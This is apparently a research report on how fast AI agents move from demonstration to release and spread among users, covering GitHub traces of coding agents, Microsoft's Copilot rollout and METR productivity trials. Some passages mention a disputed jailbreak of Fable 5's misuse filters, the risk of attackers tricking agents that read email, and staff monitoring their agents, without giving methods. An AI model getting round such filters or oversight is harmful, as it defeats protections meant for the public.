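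A favoured customer can start using an agent weeks before its general release. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, report that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had Copilot CLI through a preview programme before it became generally available on 25 February 2026. They could measure its spread among Microsoft's engineers from 5 January, seven weeks before that date.

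### Release dates of office and personal agents

Microsoft 365 Copilot was closer to an assistant than an agent when Microsoft showed it in March 2023. It drafted documents, summarised meetings and answered questions using a firm's files. Microsoft tried it with 20 firms, widened the trial to about 600, and in November put it on sale to large firms, which had to buy at least 300 seats. Smaller businesses waited 10 months from the first demonstration, until Microsoft dropped the minimum in January 2024.

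Anthropic's computer use feature lets a model operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Any developer with an account could try it on the day Anthropic announced it, in October 2024. But developers had to build their own products around it, and ordinary office workers had nothing to install. The time from demonstration to release can therefore be zero for developers but much longer for the people they build for.

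OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in a web browser, in January 2025 to Americans paying $200 a month. ChatGPT Agent replaced it in July and reached subscribers paying $20 a month within days, though not those in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first. OpenAI closed Operator at the end of August. The lag is better measured from January, which gives six months, because OpenAI had already shown the public an agent that could use a browser for a customer. Counting ChatGPT Agent as a new product would give a lag of about zero.

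OpenAI's newest agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that OpenAI launched them on higher-priced plans in September and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December.

### Demonstrations that stalled

Every product in the table reached customers in some form. Four well-known demonstrations went less smoothly.

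In May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex, a system with a humanlike voice, phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. Duplex predates language-model agents, but like them, it was meant to carry out tasks for its users. Google released it that November to Pixel phone owners in a few American cities, for restaurant bookings only. It expanded the service to 43 states in March 2019, 10 months after the demonstration. Two months later, Google told The New York Times that human operators placed about a quarter of the calls and intervened in about 15% of those the software had started.

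ACT-1, from the start-up Adept, was an early form of computer use. In September 2022, Adept published videos of ACT-1 searching for houses and updating sales records in a browser. Adept never put it on general release. In June 2024, 21 months after the videos, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several colleagues and licensed some of its technology.

The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device, came out on time but without much of what its maker had promised. Rabbit showed it in January 2024 and said users would be able to teach it to operate other companies' apps, which was its main appeal. The device reached buyers about three months later, in April, and worked with four services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and Midjourney. Rabbit opened a beta of the teaching feature to all owners in November, about 10 months after first showing the device.

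Even large, experienced companies can take a long time to release what they demonstrate. In June 2024, Apple presented a version of Siri that would draw on a user's messages and email and take actions inside apps. The presentation was a recorded video, so viewers couldn't judge how often the features worked. Apple postponed the features in March 2025 and later said they needed more time to meet its quality standard. It had still not released them at the end of 2025, 18 months after the presentation.

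For the eight products in the table other than GitHub Copilot, the median time from first showing to open access is a little under three months, with a range of zero to nine. Adding the four troubled demonstrations raises the median to between six and seven months and leaves the range with no upper limit, because ACT-1 was never released. This median counts the Rabbit R1 as released when its teaching feature arrived. Counting from the device's release instead gives a median of under five months. The exact arrival date of Siri's features doesn't affect the median, because 18 months is already well above it.

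Five of the eight products have a dated declaration from their makers. When that date is used as the end point instead, the median time is about five months, with a range of three to nine.

None of these figures is a base rate, because the eight products are well known for having been released and the four troubled demonstrations are well known for their problems. A forecaster could reasonably expect open access within six months of a new demonstration if it comes from a large AI company and some customers already have the product. Devin and ACT-1 are closer precedents for a video from a company that lets nobody else try the product, and ACT-1 was never released.

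### Why releases take longer

A maker may delay an agent because it fails too often, as Apple did, but some agents that work well are delayed too.

One reason is security, because an agent that can read a user's email and run commands can do harm if an attacker tricks it. Kapoor and colleagues chose OpenClaw for their App Store test despite its known security risks because they wanted to see how much an agent could do. They kept it on an isolated virtual machine and checked on it daily. A company selling to banks can't accept the risks that a research team can accept for two weeks. Kapoor and colleagues expect such risks to limit the use of this kind of software even as the models improve.

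Misuse is a separate problem because the danger comes from the customer. In June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of one powerful model. It restricted access to Mythos 5 and offered Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to stop people using it for hacking. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) describes Fable as essentially a locked-down Mythos. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside firms spent thousands of hours trying to get around the filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Many users then complained that the filters blocked too much. Safeguards can therefore delay a release and leave customers with a product that does less than the underlying model can.

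By November, Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to build the technology safely. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused general release until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests to a model and its answers. The company had found that they "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause delayed some launches, and it has no fixed end date because it depends on when the classifiers improve.

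Amodei announced another delay in the same essay, this one of six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that it applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, which Anthropic moved from November to January. CyberScoop instead presented it as a delay to the model's release. The delay could grow if the company is unhappy with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

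Postponing pretraining delays both the first demonstration and the release, so the deployment lag between them may not change, but pausing the release of a model that the public has already seen makes the lag longer. Anthropic is also moving staff to safety work, which might shorten the pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

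Computing supply mostly affects who gets an agent first. Google's operating system would have cost a customer $916.92 to build, or almost four years of a $20-a-month subscription. No company could include many such tasks in an ordinary plan. Operator, Dots and Google's agent teams all started on expensive plans, where fewer customers pay more for each unit of computing. Shortages can also delay access. In February 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4.5, a model rather than an agent, to $200-a-month subscribers about a week before $20 subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of graphics processors. That delay was short, though, and makers may also start with a small group to find faults before millions of people do. Outsiders can't easily separate that motive from the need to limit computing use.

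### When a government steps in

Regulation can undo a release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order followed a disputed jailbreak, a way around the models' filters.

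Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its national security concern. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, known weaknesses, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that probably no model can currently resist every jailbreak. If so, making any successful jailbreak grounds for suspending a model could keep it off the market indefinitely. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

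The episode was short, but it shows that a model can become unavailable after its general release. A firm that had built an agent on Fable 5 in the model's first three days would have lost access to it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the firm could have switched to one of them if its agent still worked with a less capable model.

Future rules may add time before release. Amodei wants legislation that requires government agencies or licensed outside bodies to test frontier models, and that blocks the training or deployment of models past certain capability levels until safety work catches up. He also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. Mandatory testing would probably delay release to customers, but the waiting period needn't do so directly because it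 applies to a company's own research. How much of the testing delay would count toward the deployment lag depends on when companies demonstrate their models, since a company that first showed its model after it had passed every test could report a lag of zero.

### Agents that the public has not seen

The same problem already affects the dates in the table. Most of the recent products were first shown on the same day customers first got access to them. The makers had working versions before then, but outsiders usually can't tell for how long.

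Suppose a company finishes an accounting agent in January, uses it in its own finance department until October, then demonstrates it and puts it on sale the same day. The release comes nine months after the first working version but zero months after the first public demonstration. If a rival demonstrated the same agent in January and released it in October, its lag from demonstration to release would be nine months, even though its customers got the agent no later.

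AI companies can withhold a model even from most of their own staff. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Sometimes a company publishes test results for a model that few people can use, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026 with Mythos Preview, giving outsiders an earlier date to count from. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders start counting too late and underestimate the lag.

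Lags from different years may not be comparable, because companies choose when to first show an agent. Cognition showed Devin nine months before it was ready to sell it. If companies now wait until they can give customers access, the measured lag would fall even if turning a first success into a usable product took just as long as before. Release dates can't rule this out, but they do support the narrower conclusion that once a large AI company shows a new agent, most of its customers now get access within months, unless the company or a government decides that the underlying model is too dangerous to release.

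## How fast coding agents spread among developers

The spread of coding agents is better documented than that of any other kind of agent, because many programmers work in public and agents often label the code they write. About a year after the first major releases, more than a fifth of established open-source projects had used a coding agent. In most of those projects, though, agents did only a small part of the visible work.

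### Traces on GitHub

Programmers on GitHub save changes to a project as commits, and often bundle several commits into a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the main version. Agents leave marks at each stage. For example, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md and by default lists itself as a co-author of its commits, while Codex starts the name of each branch (a separate line of work) it creates with its own name. Robbes and colleagues collected nearly 200 such marks, covering 63 agents, and searched 128,018 projects for them. Each project had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), and was still active when they drew up the list in August 2025.

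By 21 February 2026, 15,467 of the projects had files meant for agents or listed such files among those to keep out of the public repository. Another 12,951 had no such files, but their commits or pull requests showed traces of agents. Together, the two groups make up 22.20% of the sample.

Robbes and colleagues also give a higher estimate, 28.66%, which allows for projects that hid every trace of agent use. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the same share applies to agent-using projects without agent files, the 12,951 found through commits alone represent about 21,220, bringing the total to 36,687. They call this a very rough approximation. It assumes that people who keep agent files out of a repository are no more likely than others to hide their agent's commits, but they may well be more likely.

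Their earlier count, for the end of October 2025, gave a range of 15.85% to 22.60%. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the method, gives a looser estimate of "between 15 and 20%". The abstract of the main study still gives the October range.

The lower estimate therefore rose by more than six points in under four months. Some of that rise may come from a wider search, since the researchers keep adding to their list of marks. Without the projects identified only by an ignore list, the February figure would be about 21%. If the logistic ceiling is 100%, the rise from 15.85% to 22.20% gives a growth rate k of about 0.11 a month, and half of the projects would have used agents by about January 2027. Using 21% for February moves that date to about April 2027. Two observations are a weak basis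 for a forecast, and the true ceiling may be lower.

Growth was also uneven. An early run of the analysis that included 2024 found very little adoption that year. Growth sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several companies released agents. It slowed somewhat from September to December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues link this last rise to better models released in late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, but their only evidence is the timing.

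### Which projects adopted agents, and how deeply

The breakdown by type of project uses only agent files and ignore lists, so its percentages are lower than the overall estimate.

| Projects | Share with agent files |
|---|---|
| All projects | 12.1% |
| Youngest tenth (about a year old or less) | 26.4% |
| Oldest tenth (11 years or more) | 8.0% |
| Smallest tenth by lines of code | 6.9% |
| Largest tenth by lines of code | 15.9% |
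| Tenth with the most contributors (68 or more) | 17.9% |
| Top 20 organisations together | 17.2% |
| Microsoft | 25.8% |
| Google | 9.9% |
| HashiCorp | 2.3% |

Young projects adopted coding agents most often, which fits the common view that agents do best on new code. But large projects adopted them more often than small ones, and that does not fit this view. The difference is partly because a project with 68 contributors counts as an adopter if just one of them adds an agent file. Organisations varied widely, and some adopted agents all at once. The home-automation project ioBroker added agent files to all 48 of its repositories almost overnight.

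Among projects with visible agent commits and at least 10 commits since adoption, the median share of commits made with an agent was only 6.7%. About 5% of projects with visible agent commits had used agents for most of their commits. Large projects were more likely to have agent files but used agents for a smaller share of their commits. These shares probably understate how much of the code agents wrote, since the median agent-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human commit added 11.

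### What the traces miss and overcount

A project counts as an adopter from its first trace of agent use, even if its developers gave up on the agent a week later. More than a third of the projects with visible agent files had no visible agent commits, and about a fifth had added their files and never changed them again. Some of these must be abandoned experiments. To see how many, Robbes and colleagues looked at the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in their share of agent commits. Half of them had since added or edited an agent file, so they had probably hidden their use of agents rather than ended it, while the other half may have stopped using agents.

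The undercount is probably larger. One setting stops Claude Code from signing commits, and Codex doesn't sign them at all. Many careful developers check an agent's work and then commit it under their own names. The sample excludes private company code, where an employer pays for the agent. It also excludes projects that started after August 2025, and young projects adopt agents at more than twice the average rate.

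The agents rank differently when counted by traces instead of projects. Copilot had the most adopters in the sample of projects, but a GitHub search on 20 October 2025 returned about 4.4 million matches for Codex, 3.0 million for Claude Code and 0.6 million for Copilot. These matches are not counts of users. Codex's total also counts branches and pull-request labels separately, so a single piece of work can appear twice.

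The share of projects that use coding agents doesn't show what share of developers use them. A project with 50 contributors can count as an adopter when only one of them uses an agent, and a developer who uses an agent only at work may not be counted at all.

### First use and continued use at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues could see which engineers had access to Copilot CLI and chose not to use it during Microsoft's rollout in early 2026, which public traces can't show. They started with every employee whose job title was software engineer. They then removed members of two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, and anyone else who had or had lost a licence for it, because those people faced a different choice. They also removed engineers who had opened Copilot CLI before 5 January. Everyone who remained could use the tool and had not yet tried it. The researchers followed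 them until 29 April through logs of tool use and personnel records.

For each week, the researchers estimated the odds that an engineer who had not yet tried Copilot CLI would open it, given their seniority, years at the company, earlier coding activity and colleagues' recent use. They compared engineers within the same week and broad division. They counted an engineer as retained if they used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with first use, or roughly half of the working days.

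| Engineer's situation (compared with none) | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or more of the engineers under the same manager's manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| Direct manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| A quarter or more of regular code-review partners used it | +54% | Similar rise |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on 60 or more days in the previous 13 weeks | +83% | Down 12% to 15% |
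| Created two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |

A 216% increase in odds is a smaller percentage increase in probability. If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week, an engineer with them would have about a 14% chance.

Colleagues' use of the tool was the strongest predictor of whether an engineer first tried it. Engineers may have been imitating their colleagues, but similar engineers also tend to work together, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Engineers might also have taken a manager's use as a hint or an instruction. Seniority made a small difference to who tried the tool, and years at the company made almost none.

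Engineers who already relied on Copilot in their editors were quicker to try the new tool but slower to make a habit of it, perhaps because they could go back to a familiar one. Counting first-time users would therefore overstate lasting adoption most among these engineers, who seem the most receptive.

The paper reports how the odds varied but not the overall share of engineers who tried the tool or kept using it, so its results don't show where Microsoft was on an adoption S-curve. Two weeks is also a short period for measuring retention. ChatGPT Agent lost most of its users over months, and a two-week measure would have missed much of that decline.

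A firm can also stop its employees from using an agent they like. Soon after the study closed, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers stopped their analysis before then because the switch would have looked like enthusiasm for Copilot CLI and disappointment with Claude Code.

### What 24% more pull requests are worth

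Murphy-Hill and colleagues also estimated how much engineers produced with the tools, this time including Claude Code. They studied engineers who had used either tool between 5 and 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. For comparison, they sampled engineers who never used either tool, divided them at random into 10 groups and averaged each group's merged pull requests per day.

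A statistical model estimated how the adopters' output moved with that of the 10 groups, based on data from the 461 days before the rollout. It used the groups' output over the next 115 days to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the tools. The adopters merged 24.0% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The estimate was 29% for February and 20% for March and April, but the intervals overlap, so the gain may not have shrunk.

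The comparison removes anything that affected both groups, such as holidays or company-wide deadlines. It can't remove events that affected only the adopters, who had chosen to use the tools. If many of them were finishing a product that winter, their output would have risen anyway. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025 and found a change of -1.1%, with an interval that included zero. This makes it less likely that a long-standing difference between the groups explains the result, but it can't rule out a difference that began in January. The estimated increase also describes active engineers who used the tools in the first week, and colleagues who adopted them later may gain less.

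A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tool on three days than in weeks when they didn't use it, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Some of the increase could be because engineers who have a lot of code to write in a given week both use the agent more often and merge more.

The number of merged pull requests is an imperfect measure of work done, because an engineer can split one change into three requests, and a request can add complexity that someone has to clean up later. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They are Microsoft employees, and the tools they studied include one of Microsoft's own, although they report no explicit pressure over the results.

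*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of about 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. It compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23%, almost exactly the Microsoft figure. But the number of finished tasks and projects showed no significant increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. A shift to bigger tasks could have hidden a gain, but tasks did not appear to get bigger.

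The extra code piled up at review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. A firm can therefore use agents widely and produce more code without delivering much more software. This resembles the factories that installed an electric motor but kept the old shafts. The data end in March 2026, and firms may have found ways to speed up review since then.

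### From a slowdown to an unclear speed-up

The best-known evidence against coding tools comes from a trial that is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), although the developers believed that AI was making them about 20% faster. Robbes and colleagues point out that the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the tool's suggestions and worked interactively with an early agent instead of handing it whole tasks.

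The METR trial had a small sample of sixteen people. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown and found that the trial's results were compatible with large effects in either direction.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

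By then, developers' reluctance to work without AI was affecting the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without it. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their recorded hours a less reliable measure of the time spent on each task.

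METR has since tried other methods, which give larger estimates but weaker evidence. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that in January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff finished the tasks they gave to Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats this range as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose tasks for agents that agents do well.

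METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. They reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might spend an afternoon building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks and not been worth the time. METR therefore distinguishes speed on old tasks, speed on new tasks and value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been about their speed-ups in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group.

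The newest experiment avoids the refusals by giving everyone an AI model. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published 30 November 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because no group worked without AI, the pilot measures progress between two models, and its result can't be compared directly with the 19% slowdown.

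The slowdown measured in early 2025 is thus a poor guide to current tools, but no later trial has produced a firm estimate to replace it. The slowdown does show that people can adopt and like a tool before it saves them any time.

### Anthropic as an extreme case

Anthropic has gone much further than the typical project on GitHub. The company disclosed Claude's share of its code in its stock-market listing documents, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the amended filing, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as the daily average for 2024.

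The first figure measures depth of adoption, which is very high. The second figure, 45 times as much code, does not mean 45 times as much useful software, particularly if agents write longer code than people do and take on work that nobody would have done by hand.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only agents that people were using interactively. Output per person rose as individual employees took up new tools. But people could not read everything their agents produced. Even for non-technical staff, that would have taken half of the working week, so employees started building tools to monitor the agents instead. This is the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found in code review, at a company with far more agents.

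Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. Its experience may show what heavy use looks like, but it is weak evidence of when other firms will get there. Anthropic's engineers can ask the people who built the agent to fix it, they can use some models before customers do, and the company has reorganised its work around AI. In February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4%. That figure is seven months older than Anthropic's 90% and leaves out other agents, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat the company as typical.

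### When the clock should start

In February 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He allowed for exceptions, but said the new models could get through large, long tasks that earlier ones could not.

If that is right, it seems unfair to measure adoption time from the first demonstrations, because developers who ignored Devin in March 2024 did not yet have a working product to adopt. By 21 February 2026, at least 22% of the GitHub sample had used agents. That was 23 months after Cognition announced Devin, 12 months after Anthropic previewed Claude Code, and less than three months after December 2025, the month Karpathy singled out.

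The last of these isn't a useful measure of deployment lag, since most of the adoption came before it. Nearly 16% of the projects had used an agent by the end of October 2025, and METR's developers were already turning down paid work that autumn to avoid coding without AI. These people had evidently found AI useful, perhaps for small fixes under close supervision. Karpathy was applying a higher standard, and the sharp rise in adoption at the start of 2026 suggests that many developers noticed the same improvement he did.

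The date of the "first useful version" therefore differs by user and by kind of task. People also usually judge it in hindsight. If they decide that a product became useful when many others started using it, the lag between usefulness and widespread use will be short by definition. A controlled trial could give a firmer date, such as when users first finish their work reliably faster, but METR's late-2025 results would not yet have met that test.

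It is better to measure deployment time from the first demonstration, because nobody looking at a new demonstration knows when a useful version will arrive, and a forecast has to include that wait. The improvements along the way should also be dated, because growth can be uneven. There was almost no coding agent activity on GitHub for most of the first year after Devin's announcement. Nearly all of the growth over the first two years came in the second, after large companies had released agents built on better models.

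### Why code came first

Coding agents can get quick feedback without relying on a person. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and reports where the fault is. A test suite shows whether the program still does what it did before. The agent can use these results to correct its code many times before handing it over. An agent that writes a sales proposal has no comparable way to check its work.

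Mistakes are also easy to undo, at least until the code is in use. Version control keeps every earlier state of a project, and an agent can work on its own branch without touching the main version. If the result is bad, the reviewer closes the pull request. Developers can also run the agent in a container, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, and let it work without approving each step. Most of these safeguards existed before agents, because programmers needed protection from one another's mistakes. A company that adopts an agent for accounting may have to build similar safeguards first.

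Developers can also improve the agents they use. When an agent keeps ignoring a project's conventions, a developer can write the rule into its instruction file, and everyone else on the project benefits. In about 14% of projects with visible agent files, developers had changed those files more than 20 times. Some developers can also fix the agent itself, whereas few office workers could fix one that mishandled their invoices. Aider, an open-source coding agent from 2023, wrote 88% of the code in one of its own recent releases.

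In the GitHub data, Robbes and colleagues found that adoption of coding agents for Rust, which has a strict compiler, was in the middle of the range. It was close to adoption for Python and JavaScript, whose checks before a program runs are much looser. This complicates the argument about feedback, because languages with strict compilers should stand out if automatic checks are the main attraction. Tests, version history and review are available in all of these languages, so they may matter more than the compiler does.

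In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written pull requests that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Code can pass every test and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or break something that no test covers. Someone has to check for these problems, so agents that write code faster have left their users with more of it to review.

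## How fast office and personal agents spread

Office work leaves no public record like GitHub's, because the results stay inside companies and private accounts. As a result, most figures on use come from the firms that sell the agents. Those firms often sell three kinds of product under one name. An assistant drafts or summarises text when a user asks. An office agent carries out tasks with several steps, such as collecting figures from a firm's files and building a report. A personal agent acts through someone's own accounts, for example by sending email or buying things, and may start work before its user asks.

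Microsoft 365 Copilot began as a chat assistant and now also includes Cowork and Autopilots, according to Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call (Microsoft, 2026). The chat assistant went on sale to large firms in November 2023. Cowork, which handles multi-step tasks, became generally available in June 2026. In the same quarter, Microsoft introduced Autopilots, which are long-running agents. They include an always-on personal agent built on OpenClaw, the harness that Kapoor and colleagues used for their App Store test. Microsoft had already sold about two thirds of Copilot's current licences before Cowork's general release, so the growth in licences mostly reflects sales of the chat assistant.

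### Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft first published the number of Copilot seats (licences for one person each) in January 2026, more than two years after sales began. It has updated the count twice since then.

| Date | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 seats | Share with Copilot | Months since Microsoft first showed Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15 million | Over 450 million | 3.3% | 34 |
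| April 2026 | 20 million | No new figure | About 4.4% | 37 |
| July 2026 | Over 30 million | No new figure | About 6.5% | 40 |
| October 2026 | No new figure | 470 million | Unknown | 43 |

The January figures come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), the April count from Directions on Microsoft (2026), and the October total from *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). The April and July shares are calculated on the assumption that the number of Microsoft 365 seats grew steadily between January and October.

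Copilot's lag from first demonstration to 5% of paid seats was therefore a little over three years. Growth has sped up, from about 5 million new seats between January and April to more than 10 million between April and July. If Copilot's share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its rise from 3.3% to 6.5% in the first half of 2026 gives a growth rate k of about 0.12 a month, and half of all seats would have Copilot by about the middle of 2028. Coding agents in the GitHub sample have a much higher share, but their growth rate was almost the same, at 0.11.

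That forecast could easily be wrong, partly because discounts and bundling contributed to the growth. Copilot's list price is $30 per user per month, but Directions on Microsoft reports that many customers pay 20% to 40% less, or $18 to $24. Microsoft also began selling Copilot in E7, a bundle that includes security software and tools for managing agents, and customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months. A firm that buys E7 for its security features also gets Copilot licences, even if its staff didn't ask for them.

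The share of Microsoft 365 seats with a paid AI assistant will probably stay below 100%. Some of these seats are for "frontline" workers, such as shop and warehouse staff, and Microsoft said that recent growth in seats came mainly from them and from small and medium-sized businesses. Many frontline workers write few documents and attend few online meetings, so their employers have less reason to pay for an assistant.

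The count of paid seats also leaves out a lot of assistant use. Foley notes that it excludes consumer subscriptions and the Microsoft 365 subscribers who use Copilot Chat without the paid licence. Office workers can also open ChatGPT in a browser. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 45% of US workers used generative AI for their job in the second quarter of 2026. That survey covers one country and all occupations, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most people who use an assistant at work do so without a Copilot seat.

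### From a paid seat to regular use

A large employer can add hundreds of thousands of seats with one decision. NHS England, which runs the English health service, is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff. The accounting firm EY has deployed the E7 bundle to 400,000 employees. According to a transcript of Microsoft's earnings call, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Volkswagen announced plans in October to deploy Copilot to more than 330,000 employees. The seat count can jump in the quarter when such a contract begins, but employees may take months to find a use for the product, or never find one.

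NHS England decided to buy Copilot after a trial in which, according to Microsoft, it saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, nearly a tenth of a working day. Microsoft did not tell investors how the trial had measured the time. The method matters because people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Developers in METR's early 2025 study thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. US workers in Bick and colleagues' survey estimate much smaller savings, about 2% of all work hours, although that average includes people who don't use AI. The NHS figure is good evidence of why a large employer decided to buy Copilot, but weaker evidence of how much time half a million people will save.

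Microsoft also said in July that conversations per Copilot user had nearly doubled in a year and that average weekly engagement was on par with Outlook and Teams, its email and meeting programs. It did not define engagement. If the average covers only people who opened Copilot that week, it excludes everyone who has stopped using it. Even if people use Copilot as much as Outlook, that does not show how much of their work it does.

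Microsoft also measures how long a customer takes to reach "high usage", which means that more than 80% of its users are active each month. Microsoft says this time has fallen from months to days over the past year. The improvement may be real, but the measure counts someone who asks Copilot one question a month as active, and it leaves out customers that never reach 80%.

Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that by October daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Daily use is a fairly demanding measure, so such steep increases make it unlikely that the new seats are sitting unused. But Microsoft didn't say how many daily users there were, so the share of paid seats used daily is unknown. Fivefold growth could take a product from 2% of its paid seats to 10%, or from 15% to 75%, and the number of seats was growing too.

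Counts of logged interactions are a poor guide to how much people use Copilot, though logs of individual actions could in principle settle the question. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, had recorded more than 50 billion Copilot interactions by July. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cloud Revenues Reach $54.5 Billion in FY26 Q3* (2026), many of the events in such counts are automatic, as when Word summarises a document that someone has opened, and Microsoft supplies no baseline for comparison. An increase probably does mean more use, but it could also result from a change in what Word does by default.

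### Office agents after the assistant

Cowork has a much shorter record. In July 2026, a month after Cowork's general release, Microsoft said that thousands of customers were paying for it by usage. Each customer is an organisation, so the number of people using it could be anywhere from a few thousand to several million. Millward reports that between July and October, the number of automated tasks in Copilot nearly doubled and the number of customers paying for Copilot by usage grew by more than 75%. Microsoft did not disclose the starting number for either.

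Counts of Copilot users and paying customers will become harder to interpret. In the autumn, Microsoft merged chat, Cowork, Autopilots and its coding tools into one product, so a "Copilot user" may now be someone who asks for a summary or someone who leaves an agent running overnight. On 1 December, it switched on usage-based billing by default for licences aimed at small and medium-sized businesses. Unless these businesses set their spending limit to zero, they can start using credits without deciding to buy an agent. This alone could raise the count of paying customers.

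Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, listed nearly 40 million agents in July and more than 50 million in October, which exceeds the known number of paid Copilot seats. Registration shows that a company is tracking an agent, but not how much the agent is used. By October, customers had used Purview to audit 7.6 billion agent activities. If those came from the same 50 million agents, each had performed an average of about 150 activities in its lifetime, and an activity may be a single step in a task. This is only a rough check because the two systems may cover different agents, but it is consistent with a minority of agents doing most of the work.

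OpenAI's best figure for office agents comes from its coding product, Codex, which a million or more people were using each week for work outside software development. This shows that people will use a coding agent for office work without waiting for one designed for it. The figure doesn't measure how far Codex has spread into other professions, because some of these users may be programmers who also write reports.

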